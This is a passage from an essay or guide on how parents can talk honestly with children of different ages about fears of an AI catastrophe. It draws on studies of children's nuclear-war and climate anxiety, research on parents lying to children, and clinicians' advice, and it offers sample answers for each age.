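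Everyone in the ten-country survey was at least 16, although its title mentions children. *Children and youth in the climate crisis* (2021) gives some figures for younger people, including a British survey from 2013 in which 74% of 11- to 16-year-olds worried about how climate change would affect their future. A Swedish survey of 350 children and young adults in 2009 found much less worry. According to *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* (2026), 70% of the children in it worried little or not at all, compared with 38% of the adolescents. That fits Joanne Cantor's finding that abstract threats disturb teenagers more than younger children. But in the 2026 paper's own interviews with children and adolescents in the Galápagos, where daily life depends on the natural environment, 70% expressed fear or worry.

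*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026) is the newest study of whether climate distress harms mental health. It covered 323 people, aged about 20 on average, between 2020 and 2021. The researchers measured distress by asking participants how much 12 emotions, from "concerned" to "hopeless", applied when they thought about climate change. Higher distress was linked to rising depression and stress over the year and to lower drug use, but not to anxiety, poor sleep or heavier drinking.

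Gordon and colleagues interpret these links as effects of climate distress, assuming that they have accounted for all other relevant factors. They admit that they cannot test this assumption and that media coverage, politics or conversations with other people might explain part of the result. The year was also unusual, because Australia had just had its worst bushfire season and was in the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic. The people who reported the most climate distress were already more depressed and stressed at the start. As in the Finnish study, the fear may have harmed vulnerable young people, or their vulnerability may have made the fear harder to put aside.

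### Hope and action

Some children respond to a threat like climate change by looking for information or trying to do something about it, while others avoid the subject or tell themselves that it isn't so serious. *Children's Coping in Disasters* (2025) also describes "meaning-focused" coping, in which a child admits that the threat is real and still finds reasons for hope. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala distinguishes constructive hope, which accepts that a threat is real and rests on what people can do, from hope based on denial. Many of the young Swedes in the 2009 survey played climate change down, so their low level of worry was not necessarily a sign of constructive hope.

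Judging by the nuclear studies, children can have constructive hope while still being afraid. The most worried Californians were also the most hopeful about preventing war. In Finland, young people who were confident they could help prevent war were more anxious than those who saw no chance of changing anything. If that pattern applies to AI, parents can help a child believe that people are able to act, and don't need to remove all of the child's worry.

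Adults often tell anxious young people that doing something will make them feel better. Beardslee gave this advice in 1986, though by "action" he mainly meant learning about the problem, talking to others and coming to terms with it. Much of the research since then is about whether anxiety leads to action, not whether action relieves anxiety. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025) cites evidence that climate anxiety often prompts people to get involved, and that it can be useful when they also have hope and ways to cope. People who act because they are anxious will look anxious in a survey even if acting helps them, so comparing activists with everyone else can't show whether action brings relief.

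Taking action can also become a burden. In the interviews for *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, young people who saw themselves as activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety. A 16-year-old American recalled believing in middle school that she would die within a few years if she didn't go vegan. Someone had presumably told her that individual choices matter, and she overestimated how much hers did. A child who hears that "we can all help to make AI safe" could make a similar mistake.

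School lessons about nuclear war seem to have had little effect on children's outlook. In an undergraduate thesis, *Nuclear war anxiety and education*, Albert compared junior-high pupils who had taken a class on nuclear war with pupils who had not, and found no general difference in optimism, pessimism or feelings of powerlessness. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that a lesson about a possible catastrophe leaves children in despair, or the hope that it makes them feel stronger.

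### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI catastrophe resembles nuclear war in some ways and climate change in others, and in some respects it resembles neither.

| | Nuclear war in the 1980s | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree? | On the existence and power of the weapons, but not on the effects of a large war or how to prevent one | Broadly, that it is happening and that people are causing it | No, some fear extinction and others dismiss it |
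| Can a child see the harm? | In pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes, in fires, floods and heat | No, except in films |
| When might it come? | At any moment, or never | It has begun and will worsen over decades | Within a few years according to some, never according to others |
| What can a family do? | Vote and campaign | Vote, campaign and cut its own emissions | Vote and campaign, though a few parents work on the problem |

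The findings about silence probably apply best to AI, because they depend more on families than on the threat. Children heard about nuclear war outside the home, seldom discussed it with their parents and sometimes decided that adults didn't care. Parents and their college-age children misjudged each other's views. Nothing about AI makes these mistakes less likely. Children's worry can also grow quickly. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war more than quadrupled in six years. Surveys from before Coxon's resignation may already understate how many teenagers worry about AI.

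Some of the advice on climate change is harder to apply to AI because it assumes that the danger is certain. Gordon and colleagues describe climate distress as widely considered a rational response to a real threat, and few scientists doubt that the climate threat is real. Yann LeCun would certainly dispute the same claim about AI. A parent who wants to encourage constructive hope about AI therefore has to adapt the advice by treating catastrophe as a possibility that serious people disagree about. The nuclear debate is a better model because Beardslee describes intense conflict among experts, although nobody in that debate doubted that the bombs would explode.

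The lack of visible harm from AI could ease children's worry or worsen it. Gordon's participants had lived through a summer of fires, and some of their distress may have come from the fires themselves rather than from forecasts. Children have had no such experience with AI, which may make the danger easier to forget. But it also means they can't tell from daily life whether the danger is growing or shrinking, the way they can see that a fire is out.

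Much of the hope offered about climate change rests on people having decades to limit the damage, which will not reassure a parent who expects an AI takeover within three years. The children of the 1980s are a closer comparison, because many of them thought a nuclear war could start at any time. They at least knew what would prevent it. One of Escalona's 10-year-olds wished for Russia and Cuba to "be our friends", which was naive but roughly right. The nearest equivalent for AI is for rival companies and countries to agree to slow down, which a 10-year-old can also understand.

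The evidence on taking action applies least to AI catastrophe, because a family can help slightly with climate change by cutting its emissions but does almost nothing about AI catastrophe by giving up its chatbot. A parent can still show a child that people are working on the problem, or help a teenager write to a politician, but should not promise that this will make the fear go away.

In 1982, more than a third of American high-school seniors expected nuclear annihilation, and those who did are now in their early sixties. Parents can also use their example to show a child that people can be very frightened about the future and still grow up, work and have families. But the fact that nuclear war never came doesn't prove the danger was imaginary, since it may have been close, and it is almost no guide to the odds of an AI catastrophe.

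## How honest should parents be?

Few parents set out to lie to a child about AI. But a child may ask about it at bedtime or in the car, and a parent who hasn't prepared an answer can easily say something untrue, or true but misleading.

| What the parent does | Example | Does the child end up believing something false? |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | A girl asks why her parents were arguing. They were arguing about whether AI will kill everyone, but her father says it was about a film. | Yes |
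| Gives false reassurance | A boy asks whether AI could kill everyone. His mother thinks it might, but tells him it can't happen. | Yes, if he believes her |
| Leaves things out | A girl asks whether the chatbot on the phone could kill people. Her father says no, and doesn't mention his fears about future systems. | Not about the chatbot |
| Tells part of the truth in simple words | A boy asks whether AI could kill everyone. His mother says that some people who make AI worry about that, and others who know a lot about it don't. | No |

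False reassurance is a kind of lie, but parents seldom think of it as one, because they mean it kindly and nobody can yet disprove a claim about the future. Parents who practice age-appropriate honesty avoid both lies and false reassurance, but fit how much they say, and in how much detail, to what the child asks and can understand.

Leaving things out is harder to judge. *Lying To Our Children* (Millum, 2024), a philosophical study of when parents may deceive, argues that misleading someone with true words is usually about as wrong as lying. Its example is a parent who is glad a noisy toy has stopped working and says, "I've never seen anyone repair one of these". The father in the table answered the question his daughter asked. But if she had asked whether any AI could ever kill people, and he had replied that the chatbot was harmless, he would have deceived her without saying anything false.

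### What lying does to trust

Millum argues that lying can be wrong because it can cause harm, it betrays trust, and it takes away people's chance to decide things for themselves. Young children cannot yet decide much for themselves, so the third reason matters less for them than for teenagers. Trust matters more between a parent and child than between adults, who usually depend on each other less. Millum thinks a betrayal is worse when it shows ill will, when the relationship is close, when the subject matters to the person deceived, and when discovering the lie would change how they see the relationship. False reassurance about AI shows no ill will, but it comes from the person the child trusts most and concerns whether the child will live.

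Most parents lie to their children. Millum describes a 2009 study in which the psychologist Gail Heyman and her colleagues questioned 127 American undergraduates and 127 parents. About four-fifths of the students said their parents had taught them that lying is never acceptable. Yet 88% of the students said their parents had told them something similar to at least one of the researchers' examples of a mother's lie, and 78% of the parents admitted telling a similar lie.

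*Parenting by lying in childhood is associated with negative developmental outcomes* (Setoh, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 379 young Singaporeans. They answered questions about which of 16 common lies their parents had told them, how often they now lied to their parents, and their mental health. Those who remembered more lies tended to lie to their parents more (a correlation of 0.18) and to have more problems such as aggression and rule-breaking (0.19). The correlation with anxiety and depression was only 0.09, which could easily be chance. All three correlations are small, and even the largest accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people.

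The results also depend on what people in their early twenties remembered about their childhoods. Setoh and colleagues acknowledge that someone who often lies to their parents may be quicker to remember their parents' lies, and that troubled young people may lie more to avoid punishment. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* (Santos, Zanette and colleagues, 2017) had already found a similar pattern among female undergraduates, but it relied on memory too.

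A bigger problem for parents worried about AI is that these studies covered a different kind of lie. *Dataset on childhood exposure to parenting by lying* lists some of the statements from the Singapore questionnaire, such as "If you don't behave, I will call the police" and a warning that a kidnapper will come. Parents tell lies like these to make children obey, sometimes by frightening them. A mother who says that AI can't hurt anyone is trying to reassure her child.

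*Parenting by lying and children's lying to parents* (Low, Kyeong and Setoh, 2023) surveyed 564 pairs of parents and children, with the children aged 11 or 12. It also asked about white lies, such as praising bad piano playing, which are closer to false reassurance. Children who reported hearing more white lies also reported lying more to their parents (0.33), but the parents' reports of their children's lying showed almost no link (0.06). It is also unclear whether believing the white lies matters. In the children's reports, the link disappeared among children who firmly believed them, but in the parents' reports it disappeared among children who didn't.

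The study suggests that comforting lies often fail. When children rated how true their parents' white lies were, from 1 ("very untrue") to 5 ("very true"), the average was 3.08. Children may be easier to fool about AI, because they can't check a forecast the way they can listen to their own piano playing.

Experiments don't depend on memory. In one that Millum describes, an experimenter told some children that there was a huge bowl of sweets in the next room, then admitted that there wasn't. Among children aged five to seven, those who had been lied to were more likely to cheat at a game afterwards and to lie about it. The lie made no difference to preschoolers. But the experimenter was a stranger who had lied to get what he wanted. In other studies that Millum cites, school-age children tended to trust characters who lied to help someone else, so a child may forgive a parent's false reassurance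 more easily than a selfish lie.

*Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and found that most research concerned lies about everyday matters. It suggested that some well-meant lies might even benefit children. So there is no good evidence that false reassurance about AI harms children, and the case for honesty has to rest mainly on other grounds.

### Serious secrets

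Studies of families with serious secrets support honesty more strongly. Millum cites an Australian study that included 823 adopted people. Those who had learned of their adoption earlier, and whose families had talked about it openly, reported greater wellbeing. In another study, people who found out that their mothers had used a sperm donor often felt betrayed, and none said they were glad their parents had deceived them.

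Unlike adoption, AI catastrophe is a forecast. If it never happens, a child who was told that it couldn't may conclude that the parent was right. If it does happen, the loss of trust will matter less than the catastrophe itself. In the meantime, though, the child can discover that the parent didn't believe the reassurance. This is quite likely if the parent discusses AI on the phone or posts about it under their own name, and much less likely if the parent keeps the fear private. The risk of discovery is therefore a strong argument for honesty only when the parent is open about the fear with other people.

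Illness in the family is a closer comparison, because children can often tell that something is wrong. According to Millum, children whose mothers hid an HIV diagnosis often felt anxious and guilty without knowing what was causing the trouble at home. A small number of children who were told about the diagnosis had lasting bad reactions, but most parents with regrets about telling them regretted how they had done it rather than the decision itself.

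In 2001, Kreicbergs, Valdimarsdottir and colleagues asked parents in Sweden whose children had died of cancer between 1992 and 1997 whether they had talked about death with their dying child (*Talking about death with children who have severe malignant disease*, 2004). None of the 147 parents who had done so regretted it. Of the 258 who had not, 69 (27%) wished they had. Parents who had sensed that their child knew death was near were more likely to regret not talking about it.

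Not one parent regretted talking, but this doesn't prove that talking is always right. Parents probably talked to the children who seemed most ready for it, and nearly three-quarters of the parents who didn't talk had no regrets either. The researchers measured the parents' feelings several years later and could not ask the children. Ebell, summarising the study for family doctors, graded its evidence level 4, near the bottom of the usual scale.

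The Swedish children were certain to die soon, and many could feel it in their bodies. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, may never happen, a healthy child has no such evidence of one, and the parent will often have another chance to talk. The result about children who already knew is the most likely to apply to AI, because a parent's silence does less to protect a child who has heard the warnings and is thinking about them alone.

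Children may also imagine something worse than the truth when adults stay silent. In GoodtoKnow's *You don’t need to have all the answers*, the clinical psychologist Martha Deiros Collado makes this argument about tragic news in general. Bernard and McNall go further in their newspaper piece on AI, writing that when an adult says "That's not going to happen", the child's anxiety "goes underground and grows exponentially". They offer no evidence for this, and McNall has an interest in the subject because she founded Respectful Ways, which provides character-education programmes for schools.

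The argument that children who aren't told the truth will imagine something worse is weaker for AI catastrophe than for most bad news, because little is worse than everyone dying. But a child may still imagine that robots are arriving tonight, or that the family's chatbot is listening and waiting. Parents can correct those mistakes only if they know about them.

### The case for protecting children

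Parents often keep frightening facts from young children who can do nothing about them. Millum accepts that "a little deception" might be worthwhile to spare a five-year-old nightmares about a grisly crime on their street. An eight-year-old can do even less about AI than about a local criminal. Still, information can help a child who can't prevent a disaster, for example by explaining why her father has been so upset. Teenagers may also have decisions to make, such as what to study, and they have a stronger claim to know what their parents think.

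Another reason for restraint is that the forecasts are uncertain, and experts as eminent as Yann LeCun dismiss the danger. A parent who tells a child that AI will kill everyone, or that it certainly won't, is presenting an opinion as a fact.

The value of an untroubled childhood is harder to dismiss. If the most worried parents are right, it would be a pity for their children to spend what may be their last few years afraid. If those parents are wrong, the fear would be needless. Some children can bear the thought better than adults expect. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise (2024) writes that her older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer. But this is only one family, and the children might have answered differently on a worse day.

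These are good reasons to say little to a child who is not worried, but they don't justify saying something false to a child who asks. Deiros Collado says a child who asks a question "has already considered an answer", so the parent can no longer keep the child from thinking about it.

Parents should also consider whether a lie would protect their child or themselves. Millum argues that a lie's benefits to the parent usually should not count as a reason to tell it. A father who tells his child that an AI catastrophe can't happen may mostly be sparing himself a painful conversation.

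### When an eight-year-old asks for a promise

Suppose a mother thinks there is a 50% chance of AI catastrophe within three years. Her eight-year-old son has heard about it at school, and at bedtime he says, "Promise me AI won't kill us."

A mother who thinks there is an even chance of catastrophe has serious reasons to promise her young son that it won't happen. He is too young to do anything with the truth, and the promise might help him sleep. If the catastrophe does happen, he may feel betrayed only briefly before it kills him.

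Millum discusses a similar case, in which a child fears his parents will divorce. The parents don't expect to, though they know that couples sometimes grow apart. Millum thinks "No, we're not going to get divorced" might honour the child's trust better than a careful statement about the future. Children trust their parents to keep them safe as well as to tell the truth, and sometimes a parent can't do both fully.

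But the mother who puts the risk at 50% is more like a parent who is already thinking about leaving. Her promise would hide what she expects, and her son may find out if she talks about AI with her friends or seems frightened when it is on the news. She would also be promising something she has no power to bring about. Even Millum allows a protective lie only when there is no morally better alternative, and here there usually is one.

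She can say that they are safe tonight. Deiros Collado suggests a similar answer, "we are safe right now", for a child who asks whether a tragedy will happen again. This is true even on the mother's estimate, since a 50% chance spread evenly over three years comes to about one in 1,600 for any single day. The real chance for tonight is probably far lower, because present systems don't seem capable of causing a catastrophe. She can also promise to look after him as well as she can. If he asks about next year, she can say that she doesn't know, that she worries about it sometimes, and that many people are trying to prevent it.

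An eight-year-old may hear "I can't promise" as "yes, it will happen" and be too frightened to sleep. Some parents would then promise that it won't happen, and it would be harsh to blame them, but the reassurance would be false and they would probably have to repeat it the next night.

For a father who puts the risk at 1%, the choice is much easier.

| What the parent says | If the parent's estimate is 50% | If the parent's estimate is 1% |
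|---|---|---|
| "We are safe tonight." | True | True |
| "I don't think it will happen." | Misleading, because the parent thinks it is as likely as not | True |
| "It won't happen." | False reassurance | What the parent expects, though stated too firmly |
| "It can't happen." | False reassurance | False reassurance |
| "I promise it won't happen." | A promise the parent doesn't expect to be able to keep | More than anyone can guarantee |

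The father is in nearly the same position as the parents who don't expect to divorce. People often say "We'll be fine" when they mean that something is very unlikely to go wrong, and children learn to understand it that way. He should still avoid "can't", because he does think there is a small chance. "I really don't think so" is just as comforting, and it is true. A parent who puts the chance at 10% can honestly say "I really don't think so" too, but "It won't happen" would hide a risk that the parent takes seriously.

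### Does honesty require a number?

If a child asks only whether AI could kill everyone, the parent can answer honestly without giving an estimate or describing what different experts believe. "Some people who know a lot about it think it could" is enough, and the child can ask for more.

Suppose a boy asks his mother what she thinks, and she believes the chance of AI catastrophe is 50%. If she replies that experts disagree, she is telling the truth but hiding her own view, which is what he asked for. By Millum's standard, she has misled him. She could say "I'm quite worried about it" without mentioning 50%, which would mean little to most eight-year-olds. She can also honestly say that she would rather not talk about it at bedtime, although children can often guess why a parent doesn't want to answer.

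A teenager who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is should usually get the parent's estimate, along with the range of expert views. Without the range, the teenager may give that estimate too much weight. Geoffrey Hinton calls such figures wild guesses, and most parents know far less about AI than he does. The range alone doesn't tell a teenager much, so it helps to explain why people disagree, for example because they differ on whether companies will fix their safety problems before AI becomes much more capable. Parents who disagree with each other can say so, which at least shows that sensible people reach different conclusions.

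### What if parents stress what may go right?

In a TIME essay written two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Karnal and Kreiter warn that people may become "so consumed by what might go wrong" that they stop noticing what is beginning to go right. Both men have a financial interest in AI going well. They founded Braidwell, an investment firm whose main fund held about $3.1 billion at the end of 2025. Sen (2026) reported for Reuters that Braidwell had made AI central to its strategy and backed companies that use it to develop medicines. They may still be right, and investors in medicine may hear about useful work on AI before most parents do.

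A child who hears only about catastrophe gets a distorted picture of AI. A parent can truthfully say that scientists are using AI to look for new medicines, and a frightened child may be glad to hear it. But AI could help cure diseases and still become impossible to control, and the possibility that it will become extremely capable gives some people hope and frightens others. If a boy asks whether AI will kill him and his mother talks only about medicine, he will probably notice that she hasn't answered his question. Sharing the good news is more honest, and probably more convincing, after she has answered him.

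Parents who want to end on a hopeful note can also give false reassurance. Bernard and McNall warn adults against dismissing a child's fears, then suggest telling the child that some of the smartest people are worried and "that's exactly why they're slowing down". Their own article describes experts warning the industry to slow down, which doesn't mean the industry is doing so. In November, Paul Christiano was still urging developers to stop improving their training algorithms. A parent could say instead that some of the smartest people are worried and are asking the companies to slow down.

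## How can parents answer a child's direct questions?

Parents who have decided to be honest still have to work out what to say, sometimes in only a few minutes. Clinicians who advise families on frightening news recommend similar steps, but their advice is meant for wars, shootings and disasters, most of which have already happened when the child asks. Parents have to adapt these steps for an AI catastrophe, which may never happen.

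### What clinicians recommend

Suppose a nine-year-old girl asks her father in the car, "Is AI going to kill everyone?"

Before explaining anything, a parent should find out what the child has heard. The psychiatrist Harold Koplewicz recommends this in the Child Mind Institute's *Helping Children Cope With Frightening News*, a guide from an American children's mental health charity. In Loma Linda University's *A guide to age-appropriate conversations when the world feels overwhelming*, the child psychiatrist Cheryl Green points out that children of seven to nine hear frightening news from classmates and form their own, possibly wrong, ideas about it. A child might ask the same question after watching a clip about Jacob Coxon or after hearing from a friend that robots are coming on Friday.

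Parents also need to work out what a child wants to know. Koplewicz says that children are egocentric and tend to focus on whether something could happen to them, so a child who asks about "everyone" may mean "you and me". Younger children ask more about safety and older ones about causes, according to advice that Lincoln Daily News reported in 2017. Martha Deiros Collado, the psychologist in GoodtoKnow, suggests asking what the child thinks and feels instead of giving an answer. That can bring out the real question, but a child who gets only questions back will notice that the parent is avoiding hers, so parents should ask one or two and then answer.

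If his daughter is frightened, the father should tell her he can see it. Jennifer Louie, a psychologist quoted in the Child Mind Institute's *Kids and Climate Anxiety*, says children with a reasonable fear need to hear that they aren't making it up. The Carlat Report's *Understanding Climate Anxiety in Youth* tells clinicians not to minimise the feeling or distract from it. Louie's colleague Grace Berman also recommends expressing confidence in the child, because much of children's anxiety comes from fearing they won't be able to bear the feeling. The columnist at ParentMap calls this combination saying "both halves", and her script includes the words "I know you can handle hard thoughts". But the girl may only be curious, and telling her how scary this must be could frighten her, so in that case he could just say "That's a big question".

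A parent can answer only what the child asked, and two sentences may be enough. Koplewicz wants parents to be ready for questions about upsetting details but not to prompt them, because too much information can overwhelm a child or feed frightening fantasies. A clinician at Seattle Children's Hospital advises using simple, honest language and going only as far as the child is interested.

If the girl has something wrong, her father can correct it calmly, as Green advises, without suggesting that her whole fear is mistaken. He can tell her that no robots are coming on Friday and still admit that some scientists are worried. For children of 10 to 12, Green suggests questions such as "What evidence do you have?" That question works well on a playground rumour, but a 12-year-old who has read Evan Hubinger's post has quite good evidence. A parent who expected the question to expose an error may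 not know what to say next.

A parent should also admit what he doesn't know and tell the child she can ask again. Koplewicz warns that one conversation is rarely enough. One parent quoted by GoodtoKnow answered her seven-year-old's questions about the news in the morning, and the girl asked more at bedtime, after a whole day to think. A child who asks the same question every night for reassurance needs a different response.

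### How well does the advice fit AI?

Of the usual advice, the part about reassurance fits AI catastrophe worst. Koplewicz tells parents to explain how unusual a tragedy is and what people have done to prevent another. Parents can't call an AI catastrophe unusual in that sense, because none has happened, and experts disagree about whether the precautions are any good. Green suggests telling children that "if we stay true to what we believe in, we will be okay", which a parent who fears extinction doesn't believe. But almost any parent can truthfully use part of her wording for the youngest children, "whatever happens, we'll go through it together as a family".

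Louie's advice on climate change comes closer. She says that families who live with floods or wildfires shouldn't tell a child that one won't happen, because the child knows it might, and should talk about their emergency plan instead. No family has a plan like that for AI. Berman's suggestion that parents describe safety as "a parent job" still helps, because the child learns that she doesn't have to solve the problem herself.

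ParentMap's columnist seems to be the only clinician who has applied these ideas in print to a child's fear of AI. Her script responds to the feeling, but she doesn't say what to tell a child who asks whether a catastrophe will happen. *AI and Existential Dread* (Edgington and Nelson, 2026), a short paper, is about teenagers who feel that AI has made them replaceable, rather than those who fear catastrophe. It recommends teaching teenagers about AI's limitations and its lack of consciousness. That might comfort a girl who compares her essays with a chatbot's, but one who fears catastrophe could reply that AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, and that its limitations keep shrinking.

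The fullest of these guides, from the Child Mind Institute and Loma Linda University, cite no trial of the steps, individually or together. ParentMap's column mentions a trial in which the parent-based treatment SPACE worked as well as individual cognitive behavioural therapy. Like the script, SPACE combines acceptance with confidence, but a course of treatment for anxious children is very different from one sentence spoken in a car. The advice is based mostly on clinical experience and common sense. It is probably better than improvising, and the steps that involve listening carry little risk.

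### "Will AI kill us?"

The answers below are illustrations based on the clinicians' advice and the research on what children understand. No clinician wrote them, and nobody has tested them. The worried parent in them thinks AI catastrophe is a real possibility, perhaps as likely as not, while the sceptical parent thinks it very unlikely.

| Child's age | A worried parent could say | A sceptical parent could say |
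|---|---|---|
| About 5 | "We're safe today, and I'm here to look after you. What did you hear about it?" | "No, I really don't think so. I'm here to look after you. What did you hear about it?" |
| About 9 | "Some people who make AI are afraid that a much cleverer one could kill people one day. Other experts think they're wrong. I worry about it sometimes. But the AI at your school isn't planning to hurt you." | "Some people who make AI are afraid of that. Other experts think they're wrong, and so do I. The AI at your school isn't planning to hurt you." |
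| About 14 | "It could. Companies want to build AI far more capable than we are, and nobody knows yet how to make sure it does what we want. Some experts think they'll work that out in time. I'm not so sure. What have you read?" | "I doubt it. Nobody knows yet how to control an AI far more capable than we are, so some serious people are worried. I think engineers will work it out as they go. What have you read?" |

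In answering the five-year-old, the worried parent avoids "might" and "probably", which young children easily misunderstand, and doesn't explain how AI could kill anyone. The parent says "look after you" rather than "keep you safe" because they can keep the first promise but may not be able to keep the second.

This answer is about today, but the child asked about the future, so she may take it as a "no". If she asks again, the parent can say, "I don't know everything that's going to happen. I know we're all right today." Deiros Collado would explain even less, since she thinks children under about eight don't understand what death means. But many five-year-olds know that death is final, so a parent can't assume that a child that age doesn't understand the word "kill".

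The phrases "a much cleverer one" and "one day" help the nine-year-old distinguish the AI that people fear from the chatbot at school. Axios reported in September 2026 that experts generally agree that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT aren't plotting to end the world. That could change, so a parent who relies on it should occasionally check that it is still true. The word "sometimes" also has to be true, so a father who worries about AI every day should leave it out.

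The parents give the 14-year-old a reason as well as an opinion, so he can disagree with it. He may also know more about the subject than they do, so it makes sense to ask what he has read.

### "Will I get to grow up?"

If a child asks whether they will grow up, most parents would say "yes" without thinking, although illness and accidents mean that no parent can be certain. A parent who is sceptical about AI catastrophe can still honestly say, "Yes, I expect you will," but a parent who thinks catastrophe is as likely as not can't.

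That parent could tell a five-year-old, "I want you to, and I look after you every day so that you can." A child this age is probably asking whether something bad is about to happen to her or her parents. "I hope so" would be just as true, but a worried adult is likely to sound worried saying it. If the child seems satisfied, the parent can ask what she wants to do when she's big. If not, it is better to ask what made her wonder.

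The parent could tell a nine-year-old, "I hope so, and I'm planning for it. Nobody can promise, and I do worry about AI. But there's a good chance things will go well, and lots of people are trying to make that chance better." A parent who thinks the odds are even can say this truthfully. One who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain would have to drop the part about a good chance, and one who has stopped saving for university because of AI shouldn't claim to be planning for it.

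A 14-year-old may be asking whether it is worth making plans. A parent could answer, "I don't know, and I wish I could just say yes. You may well have a long life. I'd hate you to get to thirty and find you gave up on school because of a forecast." The parent's reasoning is that a teenager who keeps up with schoolwork loses fairly little if the catastrophe comes, while one who gives up loses a great deal if it doesn't. The teenager can check this reasoning without accepting anyone's estimate of the risk.

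### "What do you think the chance is?"

Five-year-olds seldom ask for a probability. If one asks how much AI will hurt people, "Nobody knows, but we're all right today" is enough.

A worried parent could tell a nine-year-old, "My gut feeling is that it could really happen, and it could easily not happen. People who have studied AI for years have very different gut feelings about it." Geoffrey Hinton uses the phrase "gut feeling," and most nine-year-olds know what it means. If the child insists on a number, the parent should give one and call it a guess, because refusing may make the child think the number is too terrible to say.

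A parent whose own estimate is one in five could tell a 14-year-old, "I'd guess there's a one-in-five chance that AI kills most people in the next twenty years. Experts' guesses run from almost nothing to almost certain. What would you say, and why?" This wording specifies the outcome and the time frame, which are often missing from figures in the news. Green recommends asking teenagers open questions about what they think and what evidence they see. The teenager's guess is worth discussing here because the parent's is a guess too.

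A sceptical parent could say "less than one in a hundred", but should also call it a guess.

### "Why are people building it?" and "Can anyone stop it?"

Parents can give more facts when a child asks about what people are doing now. PBS News suggests that families discuss how AI products work and why companies design them as they do. Its advice is about everyday products, but a child can ask the same questions about superintelligence.

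| Child's age | "Why are people building it?" | "Can anyone stop it?" |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 | "They think it will help people, and they can sell it." | "Lots of grown-ups are working on making AI safe. It isn't a job for children." |
| About 9 | "Many of them hope it will cure diseases, and it could make them very rich. Each company is also afraid that another one will get there first, so it's hard for any of them to slow down." | "People can stop building it if enough of them agree. Two politicians in America want a law against AI that's cleverer than us. I don't know whether they'll get it." |
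| About 14 | "Some of them think the danger is exaggerated. Others think it's real, but that someone less careful will build it if they stop. Do you think that's a good reason?" | "Governments could stop companies from building it, but they'd have to trust each other enough to agree. I don't know if they'll do it in time." |

Coxon's accusation included the race between companies, and children know what a race is. The politicians are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of how American parents reacted to the warnings, reports that they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. One of those parents, a writer with a three-year-old son, feels that a group of people is holding everyone hostage. An adult may find that a fair description of the AI companies, but a young child could easily imagine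 kidnappers. The answers therefore describe people who want ordinary things, such as money and cures, and find it hard to stop.

A child who asks "Can anyone stop it?" may also be asking whether anyone could switch off a dangerous AI. A worried parent who answers truthfully would say "maybe not", which is why many people who fear such a system want to act before anyone builds it. A nine-year-old doesn't need to hear this unless she asks, but a teenager probably will.

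Louie often reminds children who worry about the climate that many very smart people are working on it, and that it isn't the child's problem alone. A parent can truthfully say both about AI, but not that the smart people are bound to succeed. It may also help to mention people who aren't experts, such as a mother Kalaycı describes, who went from North Carolina to Washington to press her representatives to halt AI development. It is uncertain whether doing something like that makes a child less afraid.

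A sceptical parent needs to change little in the first column. In the second, they could say, "Yes. People make it, and people can fix it when it goes wrong," which is roughly LeCun's view. The parent should still admit to a teenager that some people who make AI disagree.

### Saying "I don't know"

Some parents put off the conversation because they can't explain how AI works. Deiros Collado says they don't need all the answers and their presence matters more. Clinicians find such conversations hard too. In UCSF Magazine's *How Can We Help Kids Cope with Anxiety about Climate Change?*, a psychiatrist who specialises in traumatic stress recalls feeling "stuck" when her son worried about the climate. She wasn't sure how to tell him that he was right and that things might not turn out as they hoped.

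"I don't know" can mean that the parent doesn't know or that nobody does, and it helps to say which. If a boy asks what the AI agents did to Hugging Face, his mother can say, "I don't know, let's find out", and look it up with him. If he asks whether AI will take over, "let's find out" could lead them to read forecasts for hours without settling the question. "Nobody knows, and I've looked" is more accurate and makes it easier to leave the question there. She can then add something she does know, such as that they are safe tonight.

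### When the first answer went badly

Parents who answer in a hurry will sometimes get it wrong. In the Child Mind Institute's *How to Talk to Kids About Scary Topics*, the psychologist Dave Anderson encourages parents to keep the conversation open even when they feel they handled it imperfectly. The institute's climate guide suggests that parents who start to feel overwhelmed while talking take a break and come back to the conversation when calmer. The wording below is another illustration, for a child of about nine.

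| What went wrong | What the parent could say later |
|---|---|
| The parent said that it could never happen, without believing it. | "I told you AI could never hurt us. I wanted you to feel better, but the truth is that I don't know. We're safe now, and you can ask me about it whenever you like." |
| The parent changed the subject. | "You asked me about AI in the car and I didn't answer. It was a good question. Do you still want to talk about it?" |
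| The parent got upset or said far too much. | "I was upset last night, and I may have made it sound as if something was about to happen. It isn't happening now. What do you remember me saying?" |

These are short because a long apology can leave the child comforting the parent. The last one ends with a question because a frightened child may remember only one alarming phrase, and the parent can't tell which without asking.

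How soon a parent should correct a false reassurance depends on the child. A nine-year-old who hears about AI at school may soon find out that her father is worried, so it is better if he tells her first. If a five-year-old has forgotten the conversation, her father would have to frighten her again to correct the reassurance, so he can reasonably wait until she next asks and then give a truer answer.

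### When a younger child is listening

A 14-year-old may ask his mother how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is in front of his five-year-old sister. Green advises shielding children aged three to six from adult conversations that might scare them. But if the mother says "Not in front of your sister", the girl learns that there is something frightening to hide, and the boy may feel that he shouldn't have asked.

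The mother can give a short answer that is true for both of them and set a time to say more: "Some people are worried about that, and we're all fine tonight. I'd like to talk about it properly once I've put your sister to bed." If she doesn't follow through, her son will conclude that she was putting him off. If he wants to know more before then, an article is safer than a video. A children's book on the reading platform Epic advises parents that children are least likely to come across news by accident when parents read it by themselves, and more likely to encounter frightening pictures and sounds when it is on television.

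The boy will also need to know what he may say to his sister, since she may go to him with her questions. Asking him to keep the whole subject secret would burden him and probably wouldn't work. His mother could ask him to say only that grown-ups are working on it, and to let her know if his sister seems scared. At bedtime the mother can ask the girl what she thought they were talking about. The girl may not have been listening, or she may have decided that "fine tonight" means that something will happen tomorrow.

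## When does talking make a child more anxious?

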